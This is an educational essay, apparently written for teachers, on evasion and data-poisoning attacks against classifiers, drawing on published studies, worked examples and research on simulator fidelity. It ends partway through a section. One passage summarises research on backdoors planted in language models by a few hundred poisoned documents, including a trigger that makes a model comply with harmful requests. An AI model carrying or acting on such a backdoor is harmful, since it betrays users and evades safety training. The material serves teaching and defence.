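# Teaching Adversarial Machine Learning to Non-Specialists

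## What evasion and poisoning do to a model

Adversarial machine learning studies how an attacker can make a machine-learning model fail, and how developers can build models that resist such attacks. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. An attacker can therefore tamper with the inputs to the finished model, which is called evasion, or with the examples used to train it, which is called poisoning. Early work on both came from spam filtering and computer security. A school pupil or history teacher new to the subject needs a few ideas about training and accuracy before either attack makes sense.

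Terms differ between research communities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a glossary for non-expert readers. Its taxonomy has three major classes of attack on systems that predict labels: evasion, poisoning, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data. A separate branch covers systems that generate text and images.

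### A classifier that sorts photographs

A program that sorts photographs by what they show is a classifier, meaning that it assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) demonstrates a teaching tool called AdvEx with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that researchers often use to test classifiers. It has ten labels, including airplane and automobile, with 6,000 photographs for each. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, and the classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel.

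The developer sets aside 10,000 photographs and uses the other 50,000, with their correct labels, as training data. A training algorithm runs through the training data many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its answers closer to the correct labels. The 10,000 photographs set aside are the test set. Because they were not used in training, they show how well the model labels new photographs. If it labels 9,000 of them correctly, its accuracy is 90%. In discussions of attacks, this figure is called clean accuracy because the photographs are unaltered. Accuracy under attack is measured the same way after an attacker has altered them.

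Measuring accuracy requires many photographs and an answer key, but a model computes its confidence for each photograph without a key. It gives every label a score, with the scores adding up to 100%, and the label with the highest score becomes its answer. If a photograph scores 70% for airplane, 20% for automobile, and 10% across the other eight labels, the model answers "airplane" with 70% confidence. This doesn't necessarily mean the answer has a 70% chance of being right, because nobody has checked it. The score comes from the same weights as the label, and an attack that changes the label can also raise the score.

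### Evasion: changing the input after training

Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a predictive model into a training stage, in which the model learns, and a deployment stage, in which it labels new material. Evasion happens during deployment, when the model's weights are final. The attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, and leaves the weights alone. The altered input is an adversarial example, which the NIST glossary defines as a modified testing sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave.

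Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern looks like random speckle, but they calculated it from the model. The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. Here it was 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

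The speckle worked by pushing this particular panda photograph across a boundary between labels. People who see the picture for the first time may suppose that the speckle hides a faint gibbon, but GoogLeNet classified the pattern on its own as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. Retellings usually omit this detail.

The panda's historical importance is also overstated. A paper by You and colleagues credits it with the birth of the field, but Goodfellow and colleagues, who published the image in 2014, attributed the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks to earlier work led by Szegedy. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples back to 2004 studies of spam filters. The 2014 paper contributed a fast way of making adversarial images, an explanation of why they exist, and a memorable picture.

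The definition of an adversarial example allows changes that people can see, although the panda picture may suggest otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The study covered only one product and doesn't support a general rule, but a lesson based only on the panda would leave out this kind of evasion.

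### Poisoning: changing the examples before or during training

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker controls part of the training data, by adding examples or modifying existing ones. In the photograph example, someone adds pictures of automobiles labelled "airplane" to the 50,000 training photographs. The photographs that the trained model later receives may be ordinary. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the poisoning attacker leaves the test data unchanged, but the model still performs worse on it.

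Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but can often add new data to it. Security companies, for instance, train their detectors on malicious software collected from the internet, and the people who write that software can plan for this.

The experiment by Biggio and colleagues is the usual starting point for teaching poisoning, although Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Biggio and colleagues used 100 images to train a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They then took one image, gave it the wrong label, and altered it step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors. By the end, the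 foot of the 7 had straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs they showed, adding this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The effect was large partly because the training set was so small that one image made up about 1% of it. The results also varied a good deal from run to run.

Biggio and colleagues wanted their machine to make as many mistakes as possible across all inputs. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a model that fails on everything is unusable. It is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal it.

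Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify a small number of chosen inputs and leaves its other predictions unchanged. An attacker might want one particular photograph of an automobile to be classified as "airplane". Even if that photograph were in the test set of 10,000, the error would lower accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and no developer would investigate a change that small.

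A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, a mark the attacker chose in advance, and then it gives the attacker's label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated this in *BadNets*. In their scenario, a user pays someone else to train a model to recognise US traffic signs, and accepts it only if it does well on images the user has kept back. The dishonest trainer copies some training images, pastes a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each stop sign, relabels those signs as speed-limit signs and trains on the copies along with the originals. The backdoored model reached 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified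 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Average accuracy on clean images barely changed, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was the yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a small picture of a bomb. A user who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, where the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points across 90 versions of the attack. The model still gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the digits that had the pixel.

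Stop signs with stickers appear in accounts of both evasion and backdoors, and beginners can easily confuse the two. In the evasion version, which Vassilev and colleagues describe with black and white stickers, nobody has tampered with the model, and the attacker has to find a pattern that makes it misclassify the sign. In the backdoor version, the attacker can choose almost any sticker, because training has already linked it to the wrong label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs.

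### What the attacker knows

The same attack can be easy or nearly impossible depending on the attacker's access. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the model's design but not its weights.

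The panda was a white-box attack, because calculating the pattern uses the model's own weights. A black-box attacker would have to attack the photograph sorter by trial and error. One way is to upload a photograph of an airplane, note the confidence score, change some pixels, upload it again, and keep the changes that lower the score. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries, and that attacks remain possible even when the service returns only a label. The attacker can also train a substitute classifier, make an adversarial example that fools it, and try that example on the real target. This often works because different models tend to share some mistakes.

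How much alarm a demonstration should cause depends partly on the attacker's access. Researchers study white-box attacks largely to find out what the worst-case attacker could do. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the complete training data, which they conceded was generally unrealistic, but they suggested that a set of similar data could serve instead. An attacker can flip labels without seeing the model, but needs a way to get wrongly labelled examples into the training data. A learner who hears that "one image broke the classifier" cannot judge the threat without knowing what access the attacker had.

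### Why the attacks are hard to see

The obvious way to show the panda attack, putting the original photograph next to the altered one, is ineffective when the two look identical, according to You et al. The viewer sees two pandas and two captions, and must trust that something in the second picture caused its caption. Enlarging the pattern until it is visible helps, but it also removes what made the example surprising.

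Damage to accuracy is invisible for a different reason, which is that classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy gets 1,000 of its 10,000 test photographs wrong without any attack, so one mislabelled airplane is weak evidence of damage. The harm appears only when someone compares clean accuracy with accuracy under attack over a large set of photographs. A handful of examples is not enough because, as You and colleagues stress, the same attack succeeds on some photographs and fails on others, and its strength varies with the label and the design of the model. A demonstrator who picks three striking successes may leave an audience believing that every photograph is as easy to attack. Showing only three failures would be just as misleading, because it would make the attack seem weaker than it is.

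Unlike evasion, poisoning happens while someone is collecting the training data, perhaps months before anyone uses the model. The people who later run the model may never look at that data, and looking might not help them much. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, that modern training sets are too large for anyone to inspect every example, and that large networks can store a malicious pattern that stays dormant until particular conditions activate it. A clean test set will not activate it, because none of its photographs contains the trigger.

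A backdoor can also persist when a model passes to a new owner. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored US sign model and retrained part of it on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might do with a model from the internet. The Swedish version scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by an equivalent model without the backdoor. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other model. The new owner had used no poisoned data, and the usual accuracy check would have made the compromised model look better.

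### Who counts as a non-specialist

Here, a non-specialist is a person with no training in machine learning, such as a school pupil, a teacher or a student of another discipline. Researchers who write about "novices" often mean people with some relevant training. AdvEx, by You and colleagues, is designed for learners who already have a background in machine learning and are new only to the attacks. The three learners they interviewed while planning it came from computer science and data science. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested teaching exercises on undergraduate and graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, and ten of the twelve professionals in their accompanying survey had worked with machine learning. Even the NIST taxonomy, which has a helpful glossary, is written primarily for people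 who design, deploy and govern AI systems.

Such people are worth recruiting because they are close at hand and some of them will build the models that attackers target. But they already know what a test set is and why a model can be 99% confident in a wrong answer. A fourteen-year-old would need that explained first, so their scores are likely to overstate what the same exercise would achieve in a school.

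## Two attacks worked by hand and measured on real models

Anyone who can multiply and take an average can work through a small version of each attack on paper. The arithmetic shows how changes too small to matter individually can together overturn a decision, which the panda picture alone does not explain. Paper examples simplify the attacks, and measurements on real models show which simplifications are harmless and which mislead learners.

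### Evasion with a weighted sum

The simplest classifier with two labels multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the image "airplane" if the total, called the score, is positive and "automobile" if it is negative. Suppose a photograph of an airplane scores +0.2. The attacker wants to push the score below zero without changing any input by more than ε.

In the same paper as the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a one-step recipe for this, the fast gradient sign method:

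x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original photograph, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered one. The model's weights are θ, and the correct label is y. J is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's answer fits the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts the photograph to raise it. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Multiplying by ε then moves each input by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

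For a weighted sum, this takes no calculus. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, an input of 0.50 becomes 0.49 if its weight is +0.01 and 0.51 if its weight is −0.01. Either change lowers the score by 0.0001. All the changes lower the score, so the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (the weights without their minus signs).

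A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.307, and the score falls from +0.2 to −0.107. The classifier's output changes to "automobile", although no input has moved by more than a hundredth of the brightness scale. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula for the shift as ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight size. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any single input stays the same.

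If the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether each input goes up or down by the same amount as before, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.006. Choosing the directions deliberately makes the attack about 55 times as strong, so "noise" is a misleading name for the panda's speckle.

The example depends on having thousands of inputs. With two inputs and the same weights, the shift is 0.0002, and flipping a score of +0.2 would take an ε of 10, ten times the brightness range. A teacher who draws two groups of dots with a line between them can get around this by using larger weights or starting closer to the line. But the drawing then no longer shows how an attack differs from noise, because choosing the direction of each input's change by coin toss produces the attacker's exact combination one time in four. A flat drawing is a good way to show what a boundary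 between labels is, but it cannot show an imperceptible attack.

### The same recipe on real classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and then turns that score into a percentage. Their classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s and got 1.6% of them wrong. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness scale, the error rate rose to 99%. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

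A neural network chains many weighted sums together, with a nonlinear function after each, so the gradient describes it accurately only close to the original photograph. The one-step method still works well enough that a network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The example worked by hand doesn't reproduce that confidence. The usual conversion to percentages turns a score of +0.2 into 55% airplane and a score of −0.107 into 53% automobile. If the weights were ten times as large and the photograph still started at +0.2, the attack would produce about 95% automobile. Students who had worked only the small version might expect an attacked model to have low confidence.

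The ε of 0.01 in the example worked by hand is realistic. Researchers often write ε in steps of the 0–255 brightness scale, so 0.01 is about 2.5/255, and 8/255, often written simply as 8, is about 0.031. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained an ordinary neural network on CIFAR-10, the small photographs described earlier, and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that search in many steps. The network's accuracy was 91.67% on clean photographs, 39.15% under attack at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255, 0.04% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

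Increasing ε doesn't always do much more damage to a real network, even though doubling ε doubles the damage on paper. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that error rates for the one-step method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε went from 2 to 32. This is probably because a single long step follows the slope at the starting point even after the slope has changed. Attacks that take many short steps and recompute the gradient each time avoid this problem.

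Researchers also dispute what the arithmetic explains. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument and concluded that it was false, because networks bend more along the attack's direction than along a random one. The weighted sum is still a good way to explain how small changes accumulate and a working recipe for finding attacks, but a teacher should not present it as the settled reason why networks are vulnerable.

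The contrast between chosen directions and noise also holds in real networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, calculated attack patterns with one group of networks and tried them on two others, where the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. When they turned each pattern upside down before adding it to its photograph, the changes were just as large but altered fewer than 1.5% of the two networks' answers.

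### Poisoning six numbers

An even simpler classifier is enough to demonstrate poisoning. It averages the training numbers in each class and gives a new number the label of the nearer average. Class A contains 1, 2 and 3 (average 2), and class B contains 7, 8 and 9 (average 8). The boundary is halfway between the averages, at 5, and the classifier labels all six numbers correctly. The attacker then adds the number 20, labelled A, to the training data one or more times.

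| Copies of 20 added to class A | Average of A | Average of B | Boundary | Original six labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 (100%) |
| 1 | 6.5 | 8 | 7.25 | 5 (83%) |
| 2 | 9.2 | 8 | 8.6 | 2 (33%) |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 9.5 | 3 (50%) |

One poison point raises A's average to 6.5, which puts the number 7 nearer to A's average than to B's. A second copy raises A's average above B's, so the classifier puts all the small numbers in B and the 9 in A. A third copy moves the boundary beyond 9 and returns that number to B, so adding poison doesn't always add damage, even in this example.

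The example keeps the essential feature of poisoning. The attacker never changes the numbers that the classifier later gets wrong, and the classifier applies its rule as designed. But anyone who plotted the data or discarded values above 10 would catch a 20 among single digits. To stay hidden by adding only numbers from 1 to 9, the attacker needs five 9s labelled A to cause the one error that a single 20 caused.

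Real poisoned examples need not stand out like this. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who craft their examples to blend in with good data and slip past automatic checks for anomalies. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters a training picture slightly but keeps its correct label, so a person checking the labels would find them all correct. One version adjusts the picture until the model's internal measurements of it match those of a different picture, the target. After training, the model mislabels the target.

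The six numbers also serve as both training and test data, which is poor practice in a real evaluation. A teacher who has just explained why developers keep test data separate should point this out, or keep a few extra numbers for testing.

### What people notice in attacked images

Whether people can perceive the changes depends on the attack, on ε, and on what the researchers asked people to do, although lessons on evasion commonly say they cannot. That claim is safe for the panda. According to Elsayed and colleagues, its changes are smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file cannot store them. The experiments below measured how people respond to attacked pictures, and none of them tested learners or involved teaching.

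Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online, showed them two examples of attacked pictures, and then showed each person 50 photographs of birds, in original and attacked versions. People mostly missed the smallest changes, but they spotted attacked pictures more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255, a size that researchers routinely use. A casual viewer would probably notice less, because these viewers knew to look for tampering and each saw five versions of the same bird.

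Other experiments at the same ε gave quite different results. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared attacked face photographs with the originals, side by side. They did no better than guessing at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some pictures had been altered flagged only 27.4% of the attacked ones at ε = 8. At ε = 16, viewers picked out 84% of the pictures made by one method and about 30% of those made by another. ε limits the change to each pixel but is a poor guide to how visible the whole pattern will be.

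Some attacks have no such limit and recolour parts of a photograph or regenerate it with an image-making model. Their inventors often describe the results as natural-looking. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people, after screening out colour-blind participants. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks influence what people see. They showed 38 people pictures of animals and vegetables for about 63 milliseconds each and gave them two labels to choose from, such as cat and dog. The attacks changed the pictures visibly (ε = 32). In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on pictures with the attack pattern added upside down. With unlimited time, the attacks generally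 did not change what people saw.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) opens with what appears to be the same experiment, since the numbers of participants match in every condition. Its new experiments used smaller changes and no time limit, with nearly 400 people in each. A participant might see two altered copies of one photograph of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. At ε = 2, people chose the copy that the attacker had pushed towards "cat" in 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A neural network given the same choice picked that copy 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but so weak that it is detectable only in a large group. When asked to name what was in an attacked picture, people made few mistakes even at ε = 16.

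People may also be able to guess the machine's mistake. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments in which 1,800 people saw pictures that had fooled a classifier and guessed which label it had given. They agreed with the machine 74% of the time when choosing between its label and a random one. With altered handwritten digits, 89% of people did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to machine errors, though they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda.

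Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and objected that a person can beat chance while disagreeing with the machine nearly every time. Average agreement on the digits was 16%, compared with 11% expected from guessing. They then chose the alternative labels more carefully. For a glowing orange curve that the machine had called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives but only 28.5% with the carefully chosen ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The participants seem to have picked whichever label best fitted the colours and shapes. A classroom quiz that set "volcano" against three random labels would make pupils appear to understand the classifier.

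These results support teaching a narrower claim, that people usually miss very small changes but often notice larger ones if they are looking. Demonstrations on handwritten digits need particular care because, as You and colleagues point out, the changes are so visible that learners may come to believe they could spot any attack.

### What poisoning does to accuracy

The six-number example suggests that poisoning always shows up as lower accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared two kinds of poisoning under the same conditions. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision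 trees.

In the first attack, label flipping, they picked training images at random and gave each a wrong label. In the second, a backdoor, they put a 3×3-pixel white square in the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model put in class 0 with the square added. The table gives the results at 20% poisoning.

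| Images and model | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy after label flipping | Clean accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Digits, support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
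| Clothing, support vector machine | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

In every condition, the backdoor worked on at least 96.67% of the images that carried the square. With 5% poisoning, the clean accuracy of logistic regression on digits even rose by 0.05 percentage points, or one image out of 2,000. Label flipping was easier to detect in the two linear models, but the random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on either collection, even when a fifth of its training labels were wrong. A pupil who flips labels in a classroom tool and sees no effect may therefore not have made a mistake.

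These models are older and simple, and the wrong labels were random, whereas a real attacker would choose them. Khan and Abusaqer also used only one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The large contrast between clean accuracy and backdoor success matches what Gu's team found with traffic signs and a neural network.

The pen-and-paper example can also show a backdoor if each item has a second number, a mark, which is 0 on every honest item. Class A is (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and class B is (7, 0), (8, 0) and (9, 0). The attacker adds one poison item, (8, 10), labelled A. This moves A's average to (3.5, 2.5), while B's stays at (8, 0). All six original items are still closest to their own class's average in straight-line distance, so clean accuracy is 100%. But if the attacker sets the mark on B's 8 to 10, the item lies about 8.7 from A's average and 10 from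 B's, so the classifier labels it A. The 7 and 9 are also labelled A when they carry the same mark.

### How much of the data the attacker needs

The attacker controls one in seven training items in the example worked by hand, and at least 5% of the training data in the experiments by Khan and Abusaqer. Readers might naturally conclude from these large shares that poisoning a very large model would take a correspondingly large amount of poisoned data.

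Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models, which learn to continue text. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable weights. Following common practice, they used proportionally more text for larger models, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document was a scrap of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

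The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's, about twenty times the share, yet the effect was similar. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant, with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

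Students would draw the opposite lesson from the nearest-average classifier. Suppose each class has 300 numbers instead of three, with the same averages. One 20 labelled A now moves A's average only from 2 to 2.06. Pushing the boundary past 7 takes 86 copies, or about one in eight training items. The number of poisoned items an attacker needs grows in proportion to the data, because each one moves the average of a larger class less. A large neural network can learn a rare trigger as a separate pattern, and clean text that never contains the trigger does little to weaken that pattern. Teachers who use the hand-worked example should say that it differs from large neural networks in this respect.

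The finding also has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen partly because it is easy to measure during training, and the largest model was small beside today's leading systems. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The result does not cover poisoning that aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. It would still be wrong to teach a class that an attacker must control a large share of the data.

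### What retraining on attacked images achieves

Once learners have seen an attack succeed, an obvious remedy is to train the model on attacked images with their correct labels, which researchers call adversarial training. The developer attacks the model repeatedly while it is learning and trains it on the results, so that the examples target its current weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits, and the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the retrained model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions, as one would expect from the arithmetic of coin tosses.

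Later attacks are stronger, and photographs are harder than digits. The ordinary network that Redgrave and Czajka trained on CIFAR-10 had 91.67% clean accuracy but 0% under attack at 8/255. After standard adversarial training, the same design scored 28.40% under that attack, but its clean accuracy fell to 74.39%, or about 1,700 more mistakes on 10,000 unattacked test photographs. The training helped much more against the small changes that people tend to miss, raising accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 6.46% to 62.14%.

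The best models do considerably better. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist attack, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Its developers used a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images, far beyond what a class could do. Even so, the attack makes the model mislabel about a fifth of the photographs it otherwise labels correctly. CIFAR-10 photographs are also among the easiest that researchers use.

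It is hard to say exactly how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 98 attack-resistant CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones, notes that comparisons with the best published classifiers mix up the effect of adversarial training with differences in network design. The two networks from Redgrave and Czajka allow a fairer comparison because they share a design, but they represent only one method. Their own variant, which leaves the most important parts of each training picture unaltered, reached 82.34% clean accuracy and 35.10% under attack.

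A score under attack also holds only for the attacks that somebody has tried. The second-ranked model on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a version of the attack adapted to that model. Adversarial training prepares a model for one kind of change up to a chosen size. Fazlija and colleagues explain that attackers can get around it by recolouring objects, because those changes are not bound by the limit on each pixel. Adversarial training also does not protect a model against an attacker who has already put a backdoor in the training data.

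## Experiments on realism and simplicity in teaching

A teacher can demonstrate evasion with a real image classifier or with a few numbers on a whiteboard. The classifier is realistic, but it has thousands of inputs and weights, more than pupils can follow. Researchers have compared realistic and simple teaching materials in flight schools, hospitals and mathematics lessons. They were not studying attacks on models, so applying their results to teaching such attacks requires inference.

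### Looking real and behaving correctly

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real system, but a simulation can match in appearance and not in function. For example, a flight simulator might have a perfect copy of a cockpit with controls that respond wrongly. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training*, which is about the health professions, recommends replacing the word with two terms: "physical resemblance" for how a simulator looks and feels, and "functional task alignment" for whether the task works as it does in practice. It also advises trainers to focus less on looks and more on function.

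Suppose a teacher shows a video from a car's camera and presses a key to make "speed limit" appear over a stop sign with a sticker on it. The scene looks real, but no model is running, so pupils cannot find out what happens when the sticker moves. The six-number poisoning example looks nothing like a real system, but the poisoned items do move its boundary. It is still a poor guide to how much poisoned data an attack on a large model needs. A teacher therefore has to decide which behaviour the lesson depends on and check that the simulation reproduces it accurately.

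### How much realism a beginner needs

Alessi (1988), in *Fidelity in the Design of Instructional Simulations*, argued that the best level of fidelity depends on the learner's experience. Noble (2002), in *The Relationship Between Fidelity and Learning in Aviation Training and Assessment*, applied this argument to pilots. Beyond some point, each increase in realism adds less learning, and beginners reach that point sooner than experts. The sights and sounds of a real flight, which an expert pilot readily takes in, can overwhelm a novice. Designers should therefore start with modest realism and add more as training proceeds.

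The argument combines the claim that realism has diminishing returns, so too much of it wastes money, with the claim that it overloads beginners and harms their learning. Noble's evidence for each is mostly indirect. In a 1973 study by Povenmire and Roscoe, student pilots spent 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple ground trainer while learning to fly a small aircraft. Those who passed the final flight check needed an average of 45.4, 40.3, 38.6 and 37.9 hours in the air, respectively. The first three hours in the trainer saved about five hours of flying, and the last four saved less than one. But the trainer was the same throughout, so the study shows diminishing returns from time in a simple simulator and provides little evidence about realism.

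Noble also cites two studies that are closer to the question. Koonce found in 1974 that a simulator's motion had some importance for expert pilots but no value for novices, which fits Alessi's argument. Wolfe found in 1978 that business simulations of medium complexity taught better than simple ones, so the simplest version is not necessarily the best for beginners.

Medical training offers more direct comparisons. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators, some costing nearly six figures, with low-fidelity ones. The studies covered listening to sounds inside the body, surgical techniques, and managing complex situations such as cardiac resuscitation. People trained on either type of simulator consistently did better than people with no training. Nearly all the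 studies found no significant advantage for the high-fidelity simulators, and the average differences ranged from 1% to 2%.

A study with too few participants can miss a real difference, but averages this small make a large benefit unlikely. However, the learners were practising clinical skills, while a pupil studying evasion mainly needs to understand an idea. The review also identifies a flaw in most simulator studies, which compared training with no training at all and so could not show whether the realism helped. Imperial College London's *The Wrong Question in Immersive Learning*, written twelve years after the review, reports that researchers have still not fully corrected this flaw. Research on AI lessons could easily repeat it by comparing an elaborate attack visualisation with no lesson, which cannot show that the class needed more than a whiteboard.

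*Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* also found that greater fidelity does not always improve transfer, which is the ability to apply learning correctly in a different setting. Good performance in a simulator can be a poor guide to transfer. Noble describes a 1982 study by Laughery and colleagues of trainees who already knew how to refuel bombers in mid-air. One group practised refuelling F-4 fighter jets in a simulator until all of them reached the required standard. Only 10 of 19 then qualified on real aircraft, compared with 2 of 10 trainees who had not used the simulator. The practice probably helped, but the simulator scores greatly overstated what the trainees could do on real aircraft. A teacher who tests pupils only on the tool they practised with may likewise overestimate what they can do in other settings.

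### Abstract symbols and concrete examples

A simple lesson can use either familiar objects or bare symbols. The best-known experiment comparing the two, published in *Science* by Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler, favoured symbols. Ohio State University announced the result in *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008).

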